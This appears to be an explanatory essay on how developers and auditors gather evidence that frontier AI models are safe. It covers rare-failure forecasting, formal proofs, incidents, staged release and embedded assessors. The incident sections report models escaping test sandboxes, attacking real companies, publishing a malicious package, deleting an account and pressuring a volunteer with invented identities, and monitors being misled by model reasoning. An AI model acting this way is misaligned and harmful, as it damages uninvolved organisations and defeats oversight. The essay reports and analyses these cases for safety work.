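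Language models are easier to test in one respect, because a developer can run many copies at once and a short answer takes seconds. This makes three million trials feasible. Butler and Finelli found that faster testing could similarly help with slow systems, but noted that testers must decide whether each output is correct, which can take longer than producing it. The advantage also shrinks for agents, because three million trials of a task that lasts a day would take three million days of running time.

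A repair can introduce a new fault, so Littlewood and Strigini thought that only another long run without failures could show that the repair had worked. By that reasoning, a developer that retrains a model after a bad test result cannot count all the earlier version's clean trials as evidence for the new one.

A good track record provides only limited evidence that the next release will be safe. If a method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and the observer had no prior opinion of it, the expected chance of success next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). A developer with eight safe releases could therefore claim a 90 percent chance that the ninth will be safe. This figure assumes that the ninth model resembles the others, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

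Suppose a developer layers two filters that each miss 1 percent of attacks. If they fail independently, both miss only 0.01 percent. But suppose one attack in ten is hard, and each filter misses 10 percent of the hard attacks and none of the easy ones. Each filter still misses 1 percent overall, but both miss 0.1 percent, ten times the first estimate, even if they fail independently on the hard attacks. Experiments with programs written by separate teams showed the same effect, because the teams tended to fail on the same difficult inputs. Developers should therefore measure how often their layers fail together instead of multiplying the separate miss rates.

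Regulators responded to these limits in different ways. British nuclear guidelines did not let anyone assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so plants also needed separate safety mechanisms. The aviation standard set no numerical failure rate for software and relied on good development practice. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes an aviation document stating that the available prediction methods did not deserve confidence. The nuclear approach seems better suited to frontier models because it limits how much anyone can claim for a single safeguard.

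### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Researchers have since looked for ways to learn about rare failures before they happen. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each request was to produce a harmful answer, even if it produced none in the test. They then extended the trend among the riskiest requests to forecast rarer failures.

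The logarithm of the highest success probability among the requests tends to shrink in magnitude by a steady factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests works once in 10,000 tries, and the riskiest of 1,000 works once in 100. The logarithm has halved, so the new probability is the square root of the old one. If the trend continues, the riskiest of 10,000 requests will work once in ten tries, and the riskiest of 100,000 about once in three. A developer could predict these rates from a test in which no request worked more than 1 percent of the time.

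In experiments on help with dangerous chemicals and biological substances, the team used 900 requests to predict the highest risk among 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86 percent of the time. That is accurate enough to give a warning but too imprecise to show that a model is just below a strict limit. The method also extrapolates from only the ten highest probabilities in the test, and a failure with a separate cause, such as a hidden trigger phrase, might not affect them.

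Testers can also measure rare failures by making them more common and then correcting for the change. Angell and colleagues altered a model's internal activity so that it gave harmful answers more often, then weighted each answer by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. For example, if the altered model gives a certain harmful answer in half of its tries and the original gives it once in 10,000, each occurrence counts as 0.0002 of a failure. In 500 tries the answer appears about 250 times, for a total of 0.05 failures, or 1 in 10,000 tries. This technique, called importance sampling, matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It requires access to the model's internal activity, which outside testers often lack.

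*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that estimates the probability of a rare event in stages, using only a model's answers. If 10 percent of prompts produce a long answer, 10 percent of those produce a very long one, and 10 percent of those never seem to stop, the last event has a probability of 1 in 1,000. At each stage, the program generates new prompts similar to the worst ones so far. The team used the method to study runaway and repetitive answers, in some cases with only 200 evaluations.

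Ordinary red-teaming also searches for the worst prompts, but it does not measure how common they are. The staged method does estimate this, but only among prompts that the program builds from random numbers. Eshra and colleagues say that their figures can be used to compare models but not to estimate failure rates in real use.

OpenAI tried to estimate those rates directly by having a new model rewrite the last turn of past conversations, a method it also used to compare Astra and Sol on its employees' coding tasks. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) applied this method to ChatGPT conversations and used automated graders to look for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the team ran the same graders on real conversations and compared the rates with its estimates. It analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four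 releases.

Most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The worst error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The team predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations and later found 35.2. It attributed most of the error to differences between the simulation and the real service.

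The simulation did not clearly predict rates better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. But it beat that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half, which are the cases where a developer most needs a warning. Outsiders can also check the developer's judgment afterwards if it publishes both its predictions and the real rates.

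A very large simulation will usually miss the rarest failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and then correcting for the oversampling, but this would not help with failures that arise only when a model gets new tools.

### When attackers adapt or use changes

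These methods estimate how often a model fails on a stable set of requests, but an attacker chooses which requests to send. If one phrase in a billion bypasses a model's safeguards, random testing will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time and post it online. The failure rate among attackers could then quickly rise from almost zero to almost 100 percent without any change to the model.

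*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) notes that OpenAI tested ChatGPT in detail over several months, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, July 2026) reports that people could still "consistently" circumvent the safeguards on models with dangerous biological and chemical skills. For deliberate misuse, therefore, the 3/*n* rule is useful mainly for checking a defence against a known attack.

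A change in ordinary use can also invalidate a test. Suppose a model fails on 1 in 1,000 requests in one language and never in any other. If that language makes up 1 percent of the test, the overall failure rate is 1 in 100,000. If the developer then launches in a country where many people speak it, and its share of requests rises to 30 percent, failures become 30 times as common. Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewordings could also shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

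Releasing a system can change the conditions under which it was tested. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that completes a million miles safely, but other drivers then get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them. The test results were accurate at the time but no longer reflect road conditions. A developer can limit this problem by releasing a model gradually and repeating the measurements, if early failures would be tolerable.

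### What a proof covers

A formal proof covers every possible case rather than a sample. Suppose an AI agent may spend up to $100, and a small program controls its payments. The program stores the remaining budget, *r*, which starts at 100. When the agent requests a payment of *a* dollars, the program pays only if *a* is no larger than *r*, and then subtracts *a* from *r*. The specification, the precise statement to prove, is that *r* never falls below zero.

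The budget *r* starts above zero. If it is at least zero before a request, it is still at least zero afterwards, because a refusal leaves *r* unchanged and a payment subtracts no more than *r*. The specification therefore holds after any number of requests in any order. No series of tests could cover all those sequences. In formal verification, engineers write the program and the argument in a language that a computer can read, and a proof checker confirms each step.

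Yet this program accepts negative payments, which is a serious flaw. If the agent requests a payment of −$50, the program accepts it because −50 is smaller than 100, and the remaining budget rises to $150. The proof is still correct, since *r* never falls below zero, but the agent can now spend more than its limit. An engineer can fix this by requiring payments to be positive. Even then, the proof does not cover what the agent buys.

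Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993 that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, and that the real product may differ from that description. Attackers have since broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical weaknesses in the hardware that the proofs did not cover.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend this kind of assurance to AI systems that act in the world. They argue that testing alone will never justify enough confidence in very capable systems, and that developers should instead provide a quantitative guarantee of safety. Their proposal, guaranteed safe AI, has three parts.

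| Part | What it must deliver | A weak version | A strong version |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | A mathematical account of how the system's outputs affect the world, including what is uncertain | A simulator trained on data that nobody can interpret | A causal model that experts have fully audited |
| Safety specification | A precise statement of which effects are acceptable | Human judges' general impressions | A formal definition covering a broad range of harms |
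| Verifier | A guarantee, which others can check, that the system meets the specification within the world model | A standard set of tests | A proof, or a sound upper limit on the probability of failure |

For a self-driving car, the specification could be a set of driving rules ranked by priority. The world model would describe the car's other parts, nearby vehicles and pedestrians, the road and the weather. The verifier would show that the car obeys the rules in every situation the model allows, or breaks them with no more than a stated probability. While the car drives, monitors would check that the assumptions still hold and switch to a simpler backup system if they do not.

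The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model. If the model's chance of being wrong is at most *ε* at each step, a proof covering *n* steps supports a confidence of (1 − *ε*)<sup>*n*</sup>. When *ε* is 0.1 percent, confidence falls to about 37 percent after 1,000 steps. Proofs about long tasks therefore need either an extremely accurate model or one that deliberately allows for more possibilities than will occur.

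### Can anyone specify harm?

The main objection is that nobody can write the specification or model the world for a system that people use for everything. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and illustrate it with a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person who follows it. For example, a recommended dose of a common painkiller that helps one person may injure another who has liver disease.

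Developers could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but they would need a reliable way to tell what it believes. Or they could choose something easier to measure that usually goes along with harm, such as the presence of certain words. A system under pressure to perform well may then satisfy the measure while doing harm. People also disagree about what counts as harm.

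Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the claim that the world is too complex to model by arguing that a world model can include its own uncertainty. For example, if the proof covers every response a person might plausibly make, the model doesn't have to predict which one they will make. This works when the system is safe under all of those responses. But people could plausibly respond to almost any useful advice from a chatbot in a dangerous way, so the proof would fail unless the chatbot said very little.

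A guarantee has to cover every plan against humanity that might work, but an AI needs to find only one. This weakens another reply, which is that sufficiently accurate models must be possible because an AI would have to predict the world well to carry out a complicated plan against humanity.

Their strongest reply is that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Someone who relies on 30,000 clean trials also assumes that future use will resemble the trials, perhaps without ever writing that down. But an explicit assumption can still be false, and a precise guarantee based on a poor model could inspire more confidence than an accurately reported test result.

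### Proving smaller things

Proving narrower properties is more practical. Dalrymple and colleagues list several targets, including computers nobody can log in to without the right credentials, DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips that work only in permitted places. Each has a short specification and can use a simple world model.

Engineers can make such proofs easier by planning for them from the start. *Design for Validation*, which deals with flight control, recommends designing a system so that its reliability never depends directly on quantities that nobody can measure accurately. For a frontier model, this would mean putting the most important limits in ordinary software around the model. Engineers probably cannot prove that the model will never try to leave its sandbox, but they may be able to prove that the sandbox forwards network traffic only to approved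 addresses. That proof would hold whatever the model tried to do, as long as the hardware and the list of addresses were sound, though the model could still cause harm through an approved address.

The main public funder of this research, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), has moved in the same direction. Dalrymple worked there when the proposal appeared. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme originally invited bids to develop a general-purpose form of safeguarded AI, but ARIA's *Funded projects* lists that part as cancelled. According to an interview published by ARIA (2025), the programme's tools were originally meant mainly for controlling physical systems and would now also be used to verify software and hardware.

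According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme has focused since May 2026 on better tools for mathematical assurance, which it will apply to cybersecurity. In a funding call that closed on July 1, ARIA sought the most ambitious security-critical systems that people can verify today. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* envisages fleets of AI agents that produce formally verified software. ARIA attributes the change to the rapid progress of frontier AI rather than to a failure of the original idea, but the programme now concentrates on software, for which people can write specifications.

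Verifying even modest programs has taken so much specialist labour that few projects attempted it. AI could remove this obstacle, which is the main practical one. *Formal Verification Benchmarks Are the Key to Ironclad Software Infrastructure*, by the formal verification company Galois, reports that AI systems have already verified non-trivial cryptographic software. Models still struggle to break large proofs into parts, to repair proofs after the code changes, and to find invariants, which are facts that stay true throughout a program's run, like *r* ≥ 0 in the spending example. Galois is building new benchmarks, partly because models may have memorised published proofs.

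Memorisation matters less for any single program, because a valid proof is still valid if the AI memorised it. The greater danger is a poor specification. An AI that writes the program, the specification and the proof could prove something true but useless, such as that a payment program always returns a number. People can leave the proof to the proof checker, but they still have to read the specification and decide whether it describes what they need the program to do.

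### Proofs about neural networks

Researchers also try to prove facts about neural networks, usually that small changes to an input cannot change the output in a dangerous way. For example, imagine a tiny network that controls whether a car brakes. It has two inputs, *x* and *y*, and two internal units with the values max(0, *x* + *y*) and max(0, *x* − *y*). Its output is the first unit minus the second, and the car brakes if the output is above 0.5. Sensor noise could put *x* anywhere from 0.9 to 1.1 and *y* anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6.

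The first unit then lies between 1.3 and 1.7, and the second between 0.3 and 0.7. The output must be at least 1.3 − 0.7, or 0.6, so the car always brakes. This calculation covers infinitely many inputs, but its bound is too low because the first unit cannot be at its minimum while the second is at its maximum. The output equals 2*y*, which is never below 0.8. If the car braked only above 0.7, it would still always brake, but the calculation would fail to prove it.

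Verification tools get tighter results by splitting the problem into cases, according to whether each uncertain unit is zero or positive. With 30 such units there can be about a billion combinations (2<sup>30</sup>), so the tools must rule out most of them without checking each one. The annual VNN-COMP competition compares tools on such problems, using networks much smaller than frontier models.

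Even a verification tool that could handle a frontier model would need a better definition of safety than "the output stays the same when the input changes slightly." That specification is sensible for a self-driving car's vision system, because a small change in a picture's brightness should not alter what the system detects. But adding the word "not" to a request is also a small change, and it should alter a language model's answer.

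### Why mathematics is easier than biology

Computers can check mathematical proofs reliably because the truth of a mathematical statement doesn't depend on experiments or other facts about the world. For example, the sum of two even numbers is always even. An even number is twice a whole number, so any two even numbers can be written as 2*a* and 2*b*. Their sum is 2(*a* + *b*), which is also twice a whole number.

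A proof may be millions of steps long, and an AI that nobody trusts may have written it. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a few hundred lines of code can be enough to check a proof, so people need only understand the checker and read the theorem's statement to make sure it says what they think it says. An AI system can practise against such a checker any number of times, with immediate feedback on whether each attempt is correct.

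Biology has no comparable list of definitions from which everything else follows. Whether a molecule is toxic depends on the details of human cells, which even a perfect theory of physics would not supply. Researchers have to measure these details, and the measurements may be incomplete or wrong. Whether a model can help a novice produce a virus also depends on the novice's skill, patience and equipment.

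Engineers could prove that the DNA synthesiser's software will never make a sequence on a given list, because comparing sequences is a mathematical task. But they could not prove that the list contains every dangerous sequence, because biologists have to compile it from experiments and someone may design a new pathogen that is not on it.

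## Evidence from incidents and deployed systems

No list of known dangers is complete, and some dangers are discovered only when people use a model. Users bring tasks that testers would not have invented, and they connect the model to software its developer has never seen. Rare failures also occur regularly when a model is used heavily. On a service with 100 million conversations a day, a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations happens about ten times a day. Attackers can also see what a filter blocks, try something else and tell others what worked.

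Small, frequent failures show up quickly in real use, but severe ones take longer. A model that would cause a catastrophe once every five years on average would have about an 82 percent chance (*e*<sup>−0.2</sup>) of getting through its first year without one, and by then its developer would probably have replaced it. Reporting incidents by a legal deadline can improve the next release decision, but not the one that led to the harm.

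### Hacking tests that reached real companies

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. UK AISI reported a similar incident in its own testing.

Most of the cases involved the same contractor, Irregular, which builds and runs such tests for AI developers. In its challenges, a model had to retrieve information from a fictional company. The model should have been offline but could reach the internet, and in several challenges a real company had the same name as the fictional one. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) cites a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular as the cause. The source quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) gave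 a slightly different account, saying that the connection was there for realism and that the companies had not fully agreed on procedures.

| Who ran or commissioned the test | The model's task | How the model got online | What they concluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (four incidents) | Retrieve a flag; the prompt said there was no internet access | Irregular's environment had an open connection | At first an operational failure, later also biased reasoning and recklessness |
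| OpenAI (Hugging Face) | Exploit a given program to retrieve a flag | The agents exploited an unknown flaw in software the sandbox relied on | A "warning shot": misaligned behaviour and too few safeguards on internal tests |
| Meta | Attack a fictional company | As with Anthropic | Similar to other developers' incidents, with no escape from a sandbox |
| Google | Retrieve information from a fictional company | As with Anthropic | The model thought the targets were part of the test and stopped when it realised they were real |
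| UK AISI | Solve a hacking challenge | UK AISI allowed access on purpose | Its own test design partly enabled the behaviour |

In Anthropic's most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public library of Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it within about an hour, and the model used what it obtained from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its target and deleted a user's account. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 recognised that its task had become impossible and tried eight times to give up, but the command for stopping did not work, and it went on to break into an outside system. In the fourth case, an internal research model broke into a company's system but stopped once it concluded the system was real.

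The Hugging Face attack was much larger. OpenAI had meant to keep its agents offline and apart from one another, but they got online and shared discoveries on an improvised message board, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Investigators from METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they estimate that about 1,200 agents used the board and 700 joined the attack.

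Many of these agents had tasks that were probably impossible. The benchmark has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. Most of the agents had already found a way to produce the right flag, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check this, so the attack did not improve their scores.

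### How the breaches came to light

OpenAI missed several warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and the internet. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, but the staff on call let the evaluation continue. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself and announced it on July 16. OpenAI linked the attack to its models four days later, after another alert.

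OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 test runs, and within two days it found three incidents. The two affected organisations it reached had noticed nothing. The search missed a fourth incident, which dated from January and came to light only in August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

Irregular says it told all the affected developers in late July. Meta confirmed its case in early August and promised a full retrospective (Fortune, 2026). Google's incidents had affected three companies in May. Willison (2026) notes that Google knew about them in July but did not disclose them until *The Wall Street Journal* asked in September. Google reasoned that Gemini had harmed none of the companies and had ended each intrusion as soon as it identified the company as real.

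At the end of June, the public knew of no such incident, although models from Anthropic and Google had already entered real systems. A lack of publicly known incidents is weak evidence of safety when developers decide what to look for and what to disclose.

### What the models believed

In July, Anthropic judged its incidents to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The prompts had ruled out internet access, and the models' written reasoning often described the systems they found as simulated. After a longer investigation, Anthropic conceded in September that it should not have relied only on what Claude had written to make strong claims about what Claude believed.

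Mythos 5 had considerable evidence that its surroundings were real. When Anthropic showed other copies of the model the same tool outputs one at a time, without the rest of the run, they were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic also edited the record of the run and reran the model from the edited point. Stronger hints that the internet was real led Mythos 5 to acknowledge possible harm more often but barely changed its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

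Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company had agreed to take part. In reruns, it engaged with the company's system about 69 percent of the time. Adding further evidence that the company was real, a record showing that the business was several years old, made almost no difference (67 percent). A notice that access was not permitted reduced the rate to 23 percent, and a firm instruction from the operator reduced it to zero.

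The research model's decision to stop was partly luck. When Anthropic reran the model from the point where it had stopped, it stopped again only about 5 percent of the time. Google has published no comparable reruns, so it is hard to know how reliably Gemini would stop.

A model's belief that it is in a simulation also makes follow-up tests hard to interpret. Anthropic built a simulated hacking exercise whose only solution was off limits. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. These rates therefore do not predict behaviour in real use, especially since the automated auditor was trying to provoke misbehaviour. But they cannot be dismissed, because Mythos 5 had wrongly concluded that it was in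 a simulation when it was on the real internet.

Suspecting a test seems to have made these models more reckless, so developers should want evidence that a model respects limits even when it believes its environment is fake.

### When the test is the hazard

Testing a model's hacking ability before release can be more dangerous than releasing it, because testers switch off the usual filters to see what the model can do, which leaves the sandbox as the main protection. OpenAI later found that its ordinary ChatGPT instructions and software could make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the same benchmark. Tests without them may therefore exaggerate what customers' models would do, but they are a fair warning about models that developers run internally with fewer safeguards.

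UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which testers deliberately gave models internet access. Agents acted against real people or organisations in 10 of them, nine of which were among the 43 runs that used Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent invented identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code, but the volunteer refused. UK AISI found no resulting harm, but it noticed the behaviour only because its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic.

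Some of these agents found and reused accounts that earlier agents had left behind, so their runs were not independent. The same was true of OpenAI's agents on a much larger scale. A tester who treats each run as a separate trial could badly misjudge how often a model misbehaves when it works alone.

Anthropic's conduct tests before release had not revealed misbehaviour this serious. They had never included a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with extra exercises that rewarded the model for accepting failure when a task was legitimately blocked. The version without those exercises did score slightly worse on alignment in the tests, but the difference was within normal variation and employees found that version much more usable. Anthropic released it and now considers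 leaving out the exercises a mistake.

Several remedies take little work. Testers can state which systems are off limits, check that each task has a solution, and give the model a working way to stop. Anthropic now has monitors that halt a run when a model unexpectedly reaches the internet. OpenAI expects staff to pause any activity that triggers one of its most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Real attackers have internet access, so a model tested without it may look less capable than it is. UK AISI plans to keep some access but require testers to justify it each time, which seems a reasonable compromise.

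### Releasing in stages

A developer can also limit who uses a model at first. In April 2026, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that build or maintain important software, instead of releasing it to the public. Anthropic wanted defenders to find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. It also wanted safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous output in place before it released models of this class to the public. In June it released Fable 5 with such safeguards and kept Mythos 5 for vetted partners.

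A staged release shows how a model handles real software and how often its safeguards interrupt legitimate work. If something goes wrong, the developer can end access for a few dozen organisations more easily than for millions of people. But vetted defenders have little reason to attack the safeguards, so months without misuse among them are weak evidence of what the public would do. Wider access should therefore depend on skilled red teams testing the safeguards, as well as on a good record with partners.

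The developer also has to keep records and examine them. Anthropic found its January incident about seven months later, and would have missed it if it had deleted its logs after 30 days. Keeping customers' conversations that long is harder to justify, since they may contain confidential code or personal information. The developer could keep only flagged conversations for longer, but then it couldn't search the rest for a problem it recognises later.

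Monitoring can also fail in ways that are hard to foresee. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. The monitor flagged about half when Anthropic removed the reasoning. By contrast, the monitor would probably have missed the research model's incident if that model had not described the harm in its reasoning. Running a monitor with and without the reasoning would have caught both incidents.

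OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI improved its monitoring with hindsight, and the next incident may be different.

### Replaying real conversations

Developers can also test their next model on records of past use. For example, OpenAI replayed old ChatGPT conversations to forecast how often a new model would misbehave after release, and the forecasts were rough but useful.

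Anthropic did something similar with its own incidents, placing newer models at the point in the record just before Mythos 5 committed to its attack. Mythos 5 held back in about 23 percent of reruns, Mythos 5.1 in about 85 percent and Opus 5 in all of them. But at a similar point in the research model's record, Opus 5 almost never held back. Replaying only the first incident would have made Opus 5 look completely safe in this respect.

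These replays test a single turn, which follows a history of actions the new model might never have taken. They also cover only situations that have already occurred. For example, no sample of ChatGPT conversations from the spring would have included hundreds of agents organising themselves on a message board.

### Is release the only realistic test?

Some developers conclude that they have to release models to learn how the models behave. The summer's incidents partly support this argument. Anthropic says it is an open research problem to build tests that are representative of how a model will behave in use. Releasing models gradually, while they are still fairly weak, also exposes mistakes when those mistakes are easier to fix and gives defenders time to prepare. A developer that waited for a perfect test would never release anything, and its competitors might learn more from their own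 customers.

The reply is that learning from harm is acceptable only if people can recover from it. A wrong answer about a refund is easy to correct, unlike a pandemic. Those harmed may also never have agreed to take part, as was true of the companies whose systems the models entered. In a letter to Meta, members of the U.S. Senate (2026) argued that the country could not wait for "a more consequential incident" before setting federal standards for testing, containment and disclosure.

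Learning through release is reasonable for a hosted model whose likely failures are frequent, visible and reversible, because the developer can watch for them and withdraw the model. Withdrawal also hurts people who have come to depend on the model, as the Fable 5 suspension showed. For biological weapons or loss of control, the first clear evidence might be a disaster, so the developer needs a convincing case that the model is safe before releasing it.

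Publishing a model's weights weakens the argument further. The developer cannot monitor copies running on other people's computers, so it learns less from release, and it cannot recall them if it discovers a serious problem. It could first offer the model as a service for several months, but a good record with filters and monitoring in place would not show what happens once users can remove those protections. Before publishing the weights, the developer would need evidence that the model is safe without them.

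## Auditors and tools for checking a developer's claims

Outsiders mostly have to take a developer's evidence on trust, no matter how it releases a model. Suppose a company reports that its new model solved only 11 of 40 hacking challenges. An outsider who wants to rely on that number has to check that the company released the model it tested, reported all its results and used a sound method.

A company can fail the first check without being dishonest, for example by training the model further after the tests. Omitted results are harder to detect. If a test clears a dangerous model one time in ten, a developer that runs it five times has a 41 percent chance (1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>) of getting at least one clean result to publish. Even complete results for the right model are weak evidence of safety if the testers gave it poor tools.

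Outsiders may also need to see a model long before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the most severe risks come from models that only the company's staff use, and these risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. Apollo has an interest in this argument, because it was preparing to place its own staff inside companies, but the summer's incidents support it.

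### What each kind of access permits

| Access | What an outsider can check | What the outsider still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Public use | How the released model behaves with its safeguards on | The company's account of earlier versions and internal tests |
| An unreleased version without safeguards | What the model can do | That the company releases the same version |
| The model's written reasoning | Whether the model mentions a test or a plan to deceive | That the reasoning is complete |
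| The weights | Abilities that extra training brings out, and the model's internal activity | The company's account of how it trained and uses the model |
| Training data, logs and internal test results | Whether the company left out bad results, and what its monitors missed | That the records are complete |
| Interviews with staff | Why the company made a decision, and where else to look | That people know the answer and feel free to give it |

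Companies can grant these kinds of access separately, so a reader needs to know which ones an assessor had. For a pilot review of an Anthropic risk report in 2025, METR received internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. Interviews help because someone who reads only the documents may not notice what they leave out. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, makes this point in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

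### Who controls the assessment

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both let outside assessors work inside their companies, and six companies promised the White House that they would hire auditors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes its own arrangement, and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by the nonprofit research lab Transluce, describes part of OpenAI's. Transluce is one of OpenAI's four assessors, whose terms differ somewhat.

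| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Auditors under the White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the assessor | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves each member of staff | Each company |
| Who pays | METR took no payment for its first assessment; Anthropic supplied free use of its models | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace | Each company |
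| Who may redact or delay | Anthropic can redact non-public information but cannot veto a report | OpenAI can request redactions and bars results about models it uses only internally | None of the dated commitments covers publication |
| What follows a bad finding | METR can publish its conclusion; Anthropic decides what to do | A board committee receives the unredacted report; OpenAI decides what to do | An internal team handles the problem and a board committee oversees the response |

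In none of these arrangements can the assessor stop a release.

### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September to give outside evaluators "employee-like access" and compared them to supervisors who work inside some banks. By October, six METR employees were using Anthropic's internal tools on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the METR employees can publish their conclusions without a company veto. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture, which have less access and less freedom to publish.

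METR's first large result was an estimate of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews. Answering this one question about one company therefore took roughly half a year of one person's work.

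METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic's threshold for AI research depends partly on a doubling in the pace of progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed their early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic disclosed that it had met the threshold for AI research.

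Readers cannot check most of the reasoning behind METR's estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions and list the important evidence it was unable to discuss.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee of Britain's House of Commons, asked Anthropic to explain its redactions to METR's report. White (2026) replied for the company on December 4, in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, that the redacted information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. Anthropic refused to give the committee the unredacted report, but conceded that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify.

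METR's report is best read as expert testimony. It is better evidence than the company's own claims because METR saw the data and was free to disagree, but nobody else can repeat the analysis.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise of employee-like access in September. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies models' internal activity. Transluce says its access is not employee-like.

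Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the means by which people align or control it. OpenAI set out four claims for Apollo to assess:

- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
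- Someone reading a model's reasoning would be able to detect it.

Evidence could disprove each of these claims, which makes them more useful than a general statement that the models are aligned. But Apollo may not get enough access to settle them. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that OpenAI narrowed the pilot, and that researchers at Nightingale thought Apollo might be unable to reach a definite finding.

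METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run. Transluce has six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's internal alignment tests. It can request more material, and will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. An unreleased model broke into Hugging Face, so this restriction covers the kind of model that has caused the most alarm. The full findings still go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can press the company privately.

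Apollo also cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but an employee's accurate warning might never reach the public. Apollo can at least disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

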